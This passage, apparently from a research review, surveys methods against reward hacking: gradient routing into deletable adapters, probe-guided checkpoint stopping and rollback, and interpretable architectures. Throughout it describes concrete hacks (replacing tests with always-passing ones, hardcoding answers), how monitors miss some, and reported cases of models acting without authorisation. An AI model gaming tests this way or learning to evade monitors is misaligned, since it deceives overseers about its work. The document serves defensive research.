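3. Each unflagged attempt updates both adapters. Each flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. In an anchor environment, ideally one without the loophole, the model writes some further attempts with only the retain adapter on, and these update only that adapter.
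5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The fourth step trains the model in the form the developer will release. Without the doubling in the third step, an attempt that updates only one of the two equal adapters would change the model about half as much as one that updates both. Flagged hacks would then spread more slowly than missed ones, so the monitor would act as a hidden penalty. The usual optimiser, Adam, would cancel the doubling because it rescales updates by their typical size, so Ward and colleagues calculate that size as if there were no routing.

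The earlier group of eight attempts shows how this differs from penalties and screening. It had two honest solutions, three failures and three hacks, two of which the monitor flagged. GRAFT compares each reward with the mean of the unflagged attempts, which is 0.5. Every hack therefore gets an advantage of +0.5, flagged or not, so training the full model doesn't favor hacks that the monitor misses over those it catches.

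The retain adapter is less well protected. It learns only from the six unflagged attempts, with the same advantages as under screening, so training reinforces the missed hack as strongly as an honest solution. GRAFT removes the reward for going undetected, but it keeps the deployed model from learning to hack only if missed hacks stay rare or the forget adapter absorbs most of the learning from them.

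### An arithmetic game with editable tests

The main reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B and an environment called Countdown-Code. The model gets a few numbers and a target, such as 44, 19, 35 and 98, and has to write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. It returns both its solution and the test that checks it, and earns the full reward if the solution passes the test. It can hack by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the check that it used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every hack that used an always-passing test and none of the others.

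After preliminary fine-tuning, the model hacked in 4.7% of attempts. Reinforcement learning with no intervention led it to replace the test in most attempts, and the model collapsed in two of three runs. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test but removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of attempts.

With GRAFT, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to an average of 1.6% over eight runs. On a version of the game without the loophole, the resulting model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning.

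Two control experiments help explain this result. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both adapters and then deleted one, the model solved as many puzzles but still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so the routing was necessary. When they trained only in the anchor environment, a set of programming problems, the model did not learn to hack but improved only slightly at the game. The anchor steps made no significant difference here.

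Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking less than GRAFT did and left the model worse at the game. But when only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. Inoculation prompting needs no monitor during training, so it would be the simpler choice in that setting.

The experiment is weak evidence about hacks that the monitor misses, because those hacks never became common under GRAFT. The full model could already earn the full reward by replacing the test, so the other hacks could not increase its reward.

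It does show how little of a model's hacking a developer may be able to see. Ward and colleagues imagined a developer who chooses between the other models by their reward minus twice their rate of flagged hacks. That developer would pick a penalised model that hacked in 28% of attempts. Choosing models or settings this way also selects weakly for undetected hacks, even if the monitor is never used in the reward. The researchers tuned GRAFT's own learning rate using the reward and the rate of flagged hacks, since a real developer would have no better measures.

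The forget adapter learned something broader than how to replace a test. On programming problems in a similar format, the full model hacked in 39.6% of attempts, mostly by writing the expected answers straight into its code, which Countdown-Code doesn't allow. Deleting the adapter reduced this to 9.9%, close to the model's 11.5% before reinforcement learning. But in four of five formats that differed more from the training task, the adapter added almost no hacking, and deleting it lowered performance by 3 to 7 points, evidently because it had also stored some useful skills.

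### Hacks that the monitor missed

Six toy environments provide better evidence about hacks that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on tasks such as answering questions about household objects. If the question was about colour, the model earned a bonus for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite", and the monitor missed uses of "indeed". In some of these environments, the full model continued throughout training to produce hacks that the monitor missed, but it did not come to favour them over hacks the monitor caught. Deleting the forget adapter nearly eliminated both kinds.

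These runs combined routing with a penalty for being flagged by the monitor. The researchers had trouble designing separate anchor environments for such a weak model, so they used the same environment for the anchor steps and penalised flagged attempts there. This put some of the pressure to evade the monitor on the retain adapter, though on far fewer attempts than in ordinary penalty training. Without the anchor steps, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third.

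The researchers also made the monitor overlook more of the hacks it could recognise. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every detection rate, and often cut hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of those hacks. However, models trained with GRAFT often did worse on the intended task.

GRAFT failed most clearly on addition problems that rewarded the same four words. It worked at first, when the monitor caught answers containing "indeed". When the researchers swapped the hacks that the monitor caught with those it missed, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time. In this case, the missed hacks were not stored in the forget adapter, so most of the hacking remained after the developer deleted it.

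One likely reason is that the swapped monitor caught too few hacks. Before training, about 81% of the hacks on these problems were the kind the original monitor caught, so the swapped one would have caught only about 19%. In two other environments, the swapped monitor could catch about 41% and 67% of the initial hacks, and GRAFT still worked. But the starting share can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked on the questions about household objects, where the monitor could catch only 20% of the initial hacks. The share the monitor catches after the model has settled on particular words may matter more.

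Routing can also fail if the full model stops attempting the task honestly. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model tried to hack on every prompt, even where hacking earned no reward, so the retain adapter had no honest attempts from which to learn sorting. A penalty worked slightly better because it encouraged honest sorting on more prompts.

### A larger model trained on fixed recordings

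Ward and colleagues also tried routing in supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models doing multi-step programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained reward hacks, and they labelled a random fifth of that half. The labelled recordings updated only the forget adapter, while nearly all the others updated both adapters.

Each model attempted 99 new tasks after a prompt told it to look for ways around the intended solution. The GRAFT model never hacked, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest recordings each hacked on about 30% of tasks. A model given the same two-adapter training without routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model also matched the model trained on honest recordings in the share of tasks it solved properly. Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and each method had only one training run.

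This prompt makes differences between methods easy to see, but most people wouldn't use the model this way. Without it, models trained with most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and training without routing produced more correct solutions than GRAFT did. The researchers also point out that a model that won't hack when told to is failing to follow instructions, which may be undesirable.

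### Why unflagged hacks can disappear too

Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms. In one, which they call preempting exploration, a model that already earns the full reward from flagged hacks has little to gain from trying others. This mechanism fits Countdown-Code but can't explain the supervised result, where the recordings don't change in response to the model.

Inoculation, the mechanism described for the passages about trees, shrinks the update from an unflagged hack, because the forget adapter already makes hacks likely under the full model. Absorption concerns how the two adapters share that update. If the forget adapter already has features related to hacking, the update may strengthen those instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

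A simple calculation shows that inoculation could lower a model's rate of hacking below its original level. In the proportions of the supervised experiment, 100 recordings would include 10 labelled hacks, 40 unlabelled hacks and 50 honest solutions. If each adapter contributes one number to the model's log-odds of hacking, and p is the resulting probability, then each hack pushes these numbers up by 1 − p and each honest solution pushes them down by p. If the developer drops the labelled hacks, the pushes balance when p is 40/90, or 44%.

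With routing, the full model settles at p = 0.5. At that point the retain adapter gets a push of

40 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = −5,

while the forget adapter gets

−5 + 2 × 10 × 0.5 = +5.

These cancel out, so the full model doesn't change, but the retain adapter keeps moving away from hacking and the forget adapter keeps moving towards it. This may be why the GRAFT model hacked less than the untrained one when told to look for shortcuts. The anchor recordings, which included hacks, pull the retain adapter back towards hacking, but they amount to only 1% of the unlabelled data, which in this calculation is too little to stop the drift.

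The calculation assumes that labelled and unlabelled hacks look alike to the model. That was reasonable in this experiment because the researchers randomly chose which hacks to label, but real monitors miss some kinds of hack systematically. If a missed hack has nothing in common with the flagged ones, the forget adapter doesn't make it likelier, and training on it updates both adapters equally. About half of what the model learns from the hack would then remain after deployment, and the same monitor would miss the hack again.

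The experiments don't show which mechanism contributes most to GRAFT's results. GRAFT did better than the inoculation adapters of Riché and colleagues, which train the forget adapter first and then freeze it, so inoculation by a fixed adapter probably doesn't fully explain the result. The evidence for absorption is also weak. Earlier work on routing found clear differences in gradient size between parts of the network, but exploratory tests didn't find such a clear difference between GRAFT's two adapters.

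Hu and colleagues note that all of these experiments used small models and simple monitors. None of the reinforcement learning runs used a language model as the monitor, though that would be a likely choice in practice and may have less clearly defined blind spots. The tasks in those runs also involved only a single response. The researchers didn't measure how well probes work on the finished models. There is good reason to expect that GRAFT does little harm to monitoring, because it doesn't reward a model for lowering a detector's score, but this shouldn't be assumed. A probe fitted to the full model may need refitting after the forget adapter is removed.

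### Using internal readings to decide what goes where

The gradient routing described so far relied on external labels. The experiment on trees used particular words, and GRAFT used simple checks of the model's text or a sample of labelled recordings. An internal probe could supply the labels instead, without its score entering the reward. The gradient fingerprints of Wang and colleagues could also supply them, but they are slow to compute for every attempt.

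Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent blog post that tried to avoid labels by using steering vectors. The experimenter trained Qwen3-4B on the coding puzzles in which a model can overwrite run_tests(), averaged the difference in activations between about 20 hacked solutions and their honest counterparts, and used the resulting vector to decide which attempts to route.

At first, routing reduced the deployed model's hacking rate from 32% to zero, but a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the experimenter had added hacks from another source to each batch early in training. Almost any meaningful direction, even one unrelated to hacking, could separate that text from the model's own.

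Once the model wrote all the attempts itself, the vectors were too imprecise. The experimenter scored them by F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall and has a maximum of 1. No vector built without true labels scored above 0.5, and even one fitted to the true labels reached 0.69. Precision probably matters more than recall for routing, because a false alarm sends honest work into weights that the developer will delete, while the forget adapter may still absorb a missed hack. This is an inference, because earlier studies of routing varied only the number of missing labels.

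The vectors were more useful for initialising the adapters. The experimenter gave two adapters opposite starting points along the difference between hacked and honest solutions, so that one had a head start in learning to hack. Training then updated both adapters on every attempt, with no routing and no labels. The full model hacked 52.9% of the time. Deleting the adapter with the head start lowered this to 19.5%, and the remaining model solved 17.2% of the puzzles.

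It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the vector, because a control with the starting points reversed also ended at 22% hacking and solved slightly fewer puzzles. Much of the reduction may come from deleting half of what the model had learned. The approach is still worth pursuing because developers won't have labels for hacks that nobody has thought of yet, but on this evidence it is far less reliable than routing with labels.

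### How many weights to add and where

The adapters can be small. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, argues that post-training uses relatively little data, so it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to store updates from a gigabit or less of data. GRAFT's two adapters together were about 1.2% of the size of the original weights in the smallest model, 0.7% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% in the largest. Ward and colleagues put adapters in every layer and did not systematically study how their size affects the result.

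The type of adapter matters as well as its size. LoRA, the most common type, adds the product of two small matrices to an existing weight matrix. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated hacking from honest work less well than added neurons did. They think this is because two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add together. If each adapter could represent any change to the matrix, every unrouted example would update both identically, so they tend to learn the same things. Added neurons have their own inputs and outputs and can specialise more easily. The steering-vector experiment used LoRA adapters, which may have weakened its results.

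Measurements of a model's internals could also guide how much capacity each layer gets. Sawant, in *Gradient-Based LoRA Rank Allocation Under GRPO*, measured gradient size in each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and gave larger adapters to the layers with larger gradients. This usually helps in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning on school mathematics it lowered accuracy to 70.0%, compared with 74.5% when every layer got an equal share of the same total capacity. Gradient size is therefore a poor guide to where a model needs more capacity in this setting. Sawant measured accuracy rather than how well the adapters isolate unwanted behaviour, so a different measurement might still help to choose layers for routing.

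Routing adds little compute if the implementation is efficient. Updating GRAFT on one attempt takes about as much compute as updating ordinary adapters of the same total size. A run with the 8-billion-parameter model took two to four hours on one processor. A simple implementation needs separate passes for flagged, unflagged and anchor attempts, but custom code can avoid most of that overhead. In some toy environments, hacking in the deployed model fell only after the reward had stopped rising, so a developer who ended training at that point would have deleted the forget adapter too early.

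## Stopping early, rolling back and choosing between checkpoints

Training programs regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A developer can take an internal reading at each checkpoint and use it to decide whether to continue, without using it in the loss, the reward or the data. If the reading crosses a threshold chosen from earlier runs, the developer can end the run and keep an earlier checkpoint, or go back to one, change something and resume. The readings can also help the developer choose between finished runs.

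If the developer rolls back without changing anything, the model will probably learn the same thing again. A commenter under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post that argues for training on internal readings, describes a fuller procedure for reinforcement learning. The developer monitors internal readings for reward hacking and halts training when they rise. They look for tasks in the latest batches that the model has suddenly started to solve, read its answers, and close the loophole in those tasks and any similar ones. They then resume training from a checkpoint saved before the hacking began.

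The task reward still reinforces hacks that the detector misses, but no more than hacks it catches, which is the main advantage over penalizing detected hacks. The commenter slightly overstates this advantage by arguing that training never encourages the model to hack in ways the detector misses, so the model could only learn to do so by chance.

AI companies already do parts of this. According to *Section 4b* and *White-Box Interpretability*, two sets of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts during post-training. It flagged those where SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking were above their 99th percentile, which turned up cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. A percentile is a good way to pick transcripts to read, but a stopping rule needs a fixed threshold, because if the pipeline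 recalculates the percentile for each sample, it will flag about 1% of transcripts however badly the model behaves.

Some recent pauses were prompted by models' behaviour rather than by interpretability findings. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenAI system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

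### The hope for early warning

The idea that internal readings might change before behaviour comes from older research on sudden generalisation. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) cites work from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that a network can reorganise internally before its behaviour visibly changes. In the best-known example, a small network memorised its training examples in modular addition and, much later, suddenly began to solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm it had learned and showed that the network had been building it gradually before the jump. But they could define their measures of progress only once they understood the finished algorithm, and a developer watching for an unknown fault doesn't have that knowledge.

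A more recent toy experiment used a measure that doesn't require understanding the algorithm. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese on a grid and tracked the local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity from the shape of the objective around the current weights. The coefficient rose sharply when the agent moved to a better strategy, so it mostly marked these changes as they happened. It also kept changing during some periods when behaviour was stable, but a developer couldn't tell from that alone what was about to change.

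### Seven directions, read every ten steps

The most direct test in language models is Nghiem, Ho and colleagues' *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). They computed difference-of-means directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. Using earlier runs with known results, they fitted a predictor for each model to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the true rate was above 6%.

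On three new datasets, the monitors missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. Training loss, by comparison, missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints.

However, the monitors rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and later four times. The average lead was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitors mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

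An alarm at the same checkpoint can still be useful, because a developer who has saved earlier checkpoints can go back ten steps. Advance warning matters more when the model could do damage during training, or when the fault starts developing before any test detects it.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checkpoints. If each checkpoint's reading had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a safe run would trigger at least one about 23% of the time with 13 checkpoints and about 87% of the time with 100. It therefore makes sense for an alarm to prompt a closer look rather than automatically end an expensive run.

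The monitor's calibration is also fragile. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small adapter, the same monitors missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. In those runs, most of the movement happened within the first ten steps, before the second reading. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version that had worked best missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterwards. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, and recalibration didn't solve this. Without the harmful-advice datasets and the other main source of dangerous examples, the miss rate rose to 68%, so a developer needs examples of runs that went wrong. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the monitor remains untested on reinforcement learning.

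### Other signs that a reading can come first

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found an SAE feature in GPT-4o that activates on speech by morally questionable characters. They fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures of good and bad answers. When 5% of the data was bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment on their test. Misaligned answers appeared once bad data reached 25% of the mixture for health advice and 75% for code.

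This is evidence of sensitivity, but not of early warning within a run, because each mixture was a separate model. It does suggest that a developer who rolls back should go back further than the last checkpoint that passed a behavioural test. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses "early" in a different sense, to mean near the start of a single answer. Even then, whether the signal came early depended on the model. Llama's was strongest early in its reasoning, while Qwen's was strongest late.

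A detector can only help decide when to stop a training run if it keeps working as the weights change. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a detector on a 20-billion-parameter model that hardly ever hacked, using text written by another model. They then applied it unchanged to a version of the model that had learned to hack over 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Out of 553 responses, the detector flagged every one that hacked and wrongly flagged 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning about an exploit. However, comparing the model at the start and end of a run doesn't show when the detector would first have flagged hacking.

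### Why the amount of change is a poor threshold

A simpler rule would be to stop training when the activations have moved too far from the original model's. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested this idea by training a model on harmful examples while limiting how far its representations could move. The model regained harmful abilities with much less movement than ordinary, harmless training produces. A threshold low enough to catch this would also stop many harmless runs.

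Watching only the refusal direction isn't enough to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals and found only a weak link between movement of this direction and loss of safety. Some models had become less safe although the direction had barely moved, so the researchers didn't use its movement to decide which models to deploy. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), the direction shifted most near the start of instruction tuning, so a rule that stops training when the direction moves suddenly might end a normal run almost immediately.

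Nghiem and colleagues successfully predicted misalignment from the pattern of activation changes across seven directions. They compared training on harmless answers with training on dangerous answers to the same prompts. In Llama, training on the harmless answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high.

### Stopping on behaviour alone

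Internal readings have to be compared with simpler methods, such as testing checkpoints directly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and tested about eight checkpoints from each run. Seven combinations of model and random seed became misaligned. For each, they looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code. These checkpoints had learned 93% of the task on average (range 75% to 100%).

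That is a strong result for a method that needs no access to activations, but a model that passes a test isn't necessarily safe. One early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version when given adversarial prompts. An internal reading might have detected the problem. It would also take less compute, because the behavioural test needed 720 written answers from each checkpoint and another model to grade them, while Nghiem and colleagues' reading only required processing 115 prompts.

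In reinforcement learning, developers often choose the checkpoint with the highest reward or the best validation score. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that both can mislead. Reward can also be slow to reflect a problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose steps per task spiked about fifteen training steps before its reward fell. An internal signal that changes before the reward is therefore not necessarily better than counting the agent's steps.

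Developers may even be able to predict hacking before the run starts. *SimHack* (2026) simulates how a model's behaviour will develop under a given training recipe, and it predicted when hacking would begin with a median error of 11.3%. Using it to order tasks and remove risky prompts delayed hacking by 96.6%.

To compare such methods, researchers need to agree on when hacking starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a definition for experiments where researchers plant a flaw in the reward. It defines the start as the first step where the flawed reward exceeds a clean one by a set amount and the shortcut is common enough among high-scoring answers.

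### One tested rule, and the missing experiment

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested a stopping rule based on internal readings, though they read the reward model and not the model in training. Their reward model compresses each response into a vector h. From the responses of the model before reinforcement learning, they calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors. The distance of a new response from that group is

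D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

If the vectors follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, and a response counts as an outlier if a distance at least as large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. About 2 in 200 responses should be outliers when nothing has changed. If the number rises to 40, the model is probably exploiting the reward model, and the developer stops training. Miao and colleagues report that this rule improved results with Llama2-7B. Like a probe on a frozen copy, the rule can only detect what appears in the text.

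Nobody has shown that using internal readings of the model in training to decide when to stop or rewind produces a better model than ending training a little earlier. The experiment that would settle this has not been run. Researchers would let a preset threshold on the readings end or rewind some runs, use a behavioural test needing similar resources for others, and compare the finished models' abilities and remaining faults. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (May 2026) still listed a preliminary step, tracking internal measures and behaviour together through fine-tuning, as future work.

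### How much selection a choice adds

Choosing one of 32 checkpoints by a detector's reading applies at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of selection, so it can make any given kind of checkpoint at most 32 times as likely to be chosen. If 1 checkpoint in 10,000 has a serious fault that the detector misreads as safe, picking the lowest of 32 readings gives at most a 0.32% chance of choosing such a checkpoint. The selection is usually weaker than this because neighbouring checkpoints are very similar.

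By comparison, a penalty based on one yes-or-no verdict per attempt could add up to about 51,000 bits of information to the weights in the coding benchmark, because each run had about 51,000 training attempts. Much of that information would be redundant, but the difference is still enormous.

The advantage shrinks if the developer keeps stopping, adjusting and retraining. Three rounds with 32 options each provide up to 15 bits, enough in principle to make a rare fault 32,768 times as likely, so the developer can no longer assume that the 1-in-10,000 fault will stay rare. How close a developer comes to this limit depends on what guides the changes. Reading the flagged answers and repairing a faulty test mostly uses information about the task. But a developer who tries different data mixtures until the detector stops flagging the model is searching for a model that passes the detector, whether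 or not it is sound.

This kind of iteration can still be worthwhile. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests using detectors this way to study how to prevent misalignment, and notes that this is more useful the more robust the detector is. A developer should at least count the rounds, including abandoned runs, when deciding how much to trust a clean reading.

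### Discarding a run or training on the signal

Suppose that 90% of training runs produce a sound model, 9% produce a flawed model that the detector catches, and 1% produce a flawed model that it misses. If the developer discards every run that the detector flags, 91% of the runs remain, and about 1.1% of those (1 in 91) are flawed.

If the developer instead trains on the detector's signal, and this repairs a fraction f of the 9% of models with detectable flaws but hides the flaw in the rest, all the models pass and the flawed share is 1% + 9% × (1 − f). To match the 1.1% from discarding, f has to be about 98.9%. If training repaired 90% of the detectable flaws, 1.9% of the models would still be flawed.

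Another commenter under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gave the general inequality. If p_c is the share of runs with a flaw that the detector catches and p_u the share with one it misses, training on the signal is better only if it leaves a share of undetected flawed models, q_u, such that

q_u < p_u / (1 − p_c).

Under the assumptions above, the break-even repair rate is 1 − p_u/(1 − p_c). The table shows how it depends on the starting point.

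| Sound | Flawed, caught | Flawed, missed | Flawed after discarding | Repair rate needed | Runs per model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 5.3% | 94.7% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 16.7% | 83.3% | 1.67 |
| 10% | 81% | 9% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 5.26 |

Discarding runs is most attractive when most runs are sound and the detector is good. In the first row, it takes only about 10% more compute per model kept. In the last row, a developer does more than five runs for each model kept, and that model is still flawed almost half the time. For a frontier laboratory, discarding even one run may be too expensive, which makes rolling back to a checkpoint more realistic.

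The calculation assumes that a new run's chance of having the flaw is independent of earlier runs. If the flaw comes from the data or the reward, every run with the same recipe may have it. Schreiber and Goldstein's results fall between these two cases, since two models became misaligned with both random seeds and three with only one. The calculation also assumes that the detector never flags a sound model, that training on the signal doesn't damage sound models, and that it doesn't repair flaws the detector misses. The last assumption may be too pessimistic. If training also repaired half of the missed flaws, repairing 93.3% of the caught ones would be enough in the first row.

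The post's author objected to treating whole models as aligned or misaligned, because a real model misbehaves only some of the time. The author would rather ask how training changes one model's mix of behaviours. The objection is fair for reward hacking, where a penalty can make cheating rarer without eliminating it. The inequality fits better when a developer must decide whether to release a finished model.

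## Choosing an architecture that is easier to read

Researchers use probes and SAEs to try to recover structure from networks that were not designed to be easy to interpret. A developer can instead choose an architecture that makes part of the network readable from the start. One option is a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for concepts named in advance. Another is to remove most of the connections between neurons so that researchers can trace the rest.

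A concept bottleneck needs extra losses to keep each unit representing the concept it is named after, and those losses act on the model's internals. Choosing an architecture may therefore not be the safest entry point for later monitoring, even though the design itself stays the same throughout training and can't change in response to a detector.

### How Steerling-8B represents concepts

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, with a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output layer. (It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right.) The module splits the final activation vector h into a sum:

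h = k + u + ε.

Here k comes from about 33,000 known concepts with human-readable labels, u comes from about 100,000 unknown concepts that the model forms during training, and ε is the remainder. The module multiplies each concept's direction by a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present, then adds the results.

Because the output layer is linear, the raw score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. For example, if the word "goal" has a raw score of 6, football and other known concepts might contribute 3, unknown concepts 2 and the remainder 1. This breakdown covers only the last step. The layers that compute h are ordinary transformer layers, and Guide Labs doesn't claim to explain them.

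To get the labels, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages and grouped the tags into concepts. A small classifier then labelled the whole pretraining corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, passage by passage.

The concept loss trains the scores of the known concepts to match these labels. Each label applies to a whole passage rather than to specific tokens, so the loss combines the scores kₜ of the passage's masked tokens into one probability, 1 − ∏(1 − kₜ). If two masked tokens each score 0.5 for football and the rest score 0, the passage gets a probability of 0.75.

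The reconstruction loss is ‖u − (h − k\*)‖², where k\* is what k would be if every known concept had its correct score. It trains the unknown concepts to account for the part of h that the known ones don't. The independence loss penalises covariance between k and u, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones. During pretraining, gradients from these two losses reach only the part of the module that computes u, while the concept loss also trains the transformer.

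The language-modelling loss pushes concept scores away from their labels, because the model can predict text better if a score also carries other useful information. To limit this, Guide Labs at first passed the correct concept scores to the output layer, then gradually replaced them with the model's own.

### Training the model to respond to steering

Since the model uses these concept directions to predict words, adding one to its activations should steer it towards that concept. Near the end of pretraining, this worked poorly. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added the corresponding directions, and steering made the text less fluent. Guide Labs says this happened because no directions had been added during training.

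The company therefore trained on a further 150 billion tokens, with four steering phases of 90 steps each near the start. During these phases, the training program adds a concept's direction at masked tokens that express the concept. One loss pushes the concept's score towards 1 at those tokens, and another raises the total probability of words characteristic of the concept. The program keeps the language-modelling loss but turns off the concept, reconstruction and independence losses.

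To measure the downside of the steering phases, Guide Labs ran 10 billion tokens of training with and without them. Benchmark results are percentages, and a language model judge gave the two steering scores on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Test | Without steering phases | With steering phases |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.0 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 49.9 | 50.5 |
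| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Presence of the concept when steered | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Quality of the text when steered | 0.99 | 1.14 |

The average over the five benchmarks fell only from 52.0 to 51.9, so steering training seems to reduce capability hardly at all. The phases mainly improved the quality of steered text, since the score for the concept's presence had already risen from 1.07 to 1.21 in the run without them. Even in the finished model, steering reached a combined score of only 1.15, about the same as the 1.16 the pretrained model had reached when a prompt simply described the concept.

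Both models in this comparison have the concept module, so the result gives no information about what the module itself costs.

### What the concept module costs

Guide Labs addressed that question by training small models with and without the module, across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. It concluded that the module adds a small, fixed offset to the scaling exponents and not a growing penalty. But the effect of a fixed offset in an exponent grows with compute. In the left-to-right models, the best model size for compute C grew as C^0.528 without the module and C^0.621 with it, so a thousandfold increase in compute nearly doubles the ratio between the two sizes.

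The loss fell faster with compute in the models that had the module. Guide Labs attributes this to the concept library, which is the same size in every model and so takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and makes the improvement look steeper, so the faster fall may not mean that the penalty disappears at scale. The library's shrinking share still benefits larger models.

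In a more direct test of a strict bottleneck, the researchers removed the remainder ε from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to go through a known or unknown concept. Accuracy on HellaSwag ended at about 31% instead of 36%. The language-modelling loss was also clearly worse throughout, and Guide Labs kept the remainder.

Comparisons with other companies' models can't isolate the module's effect on performance. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8 but used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. After instruction tuning, the gap was wider on a different set of tests, where Steerling scored 33.6 and five other models averaged 45.4. The other models also differed in their data and methods, and Guide Labs traced some of Steerling's early weaknesses to masking too many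 tokens and to a shortage of mathematics and code. Comparing Steerling with an 8-billion-parameter model trained without the module on the same data and compute would show the module's effect much more clearly.

### Networks with most of their weights removed

A weight-sparse transformer, in which most weights are zero, needs no list of concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models of this kind on Python code. After every update, the training program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

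To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

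The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. A circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over the whole context, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, even in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many single weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

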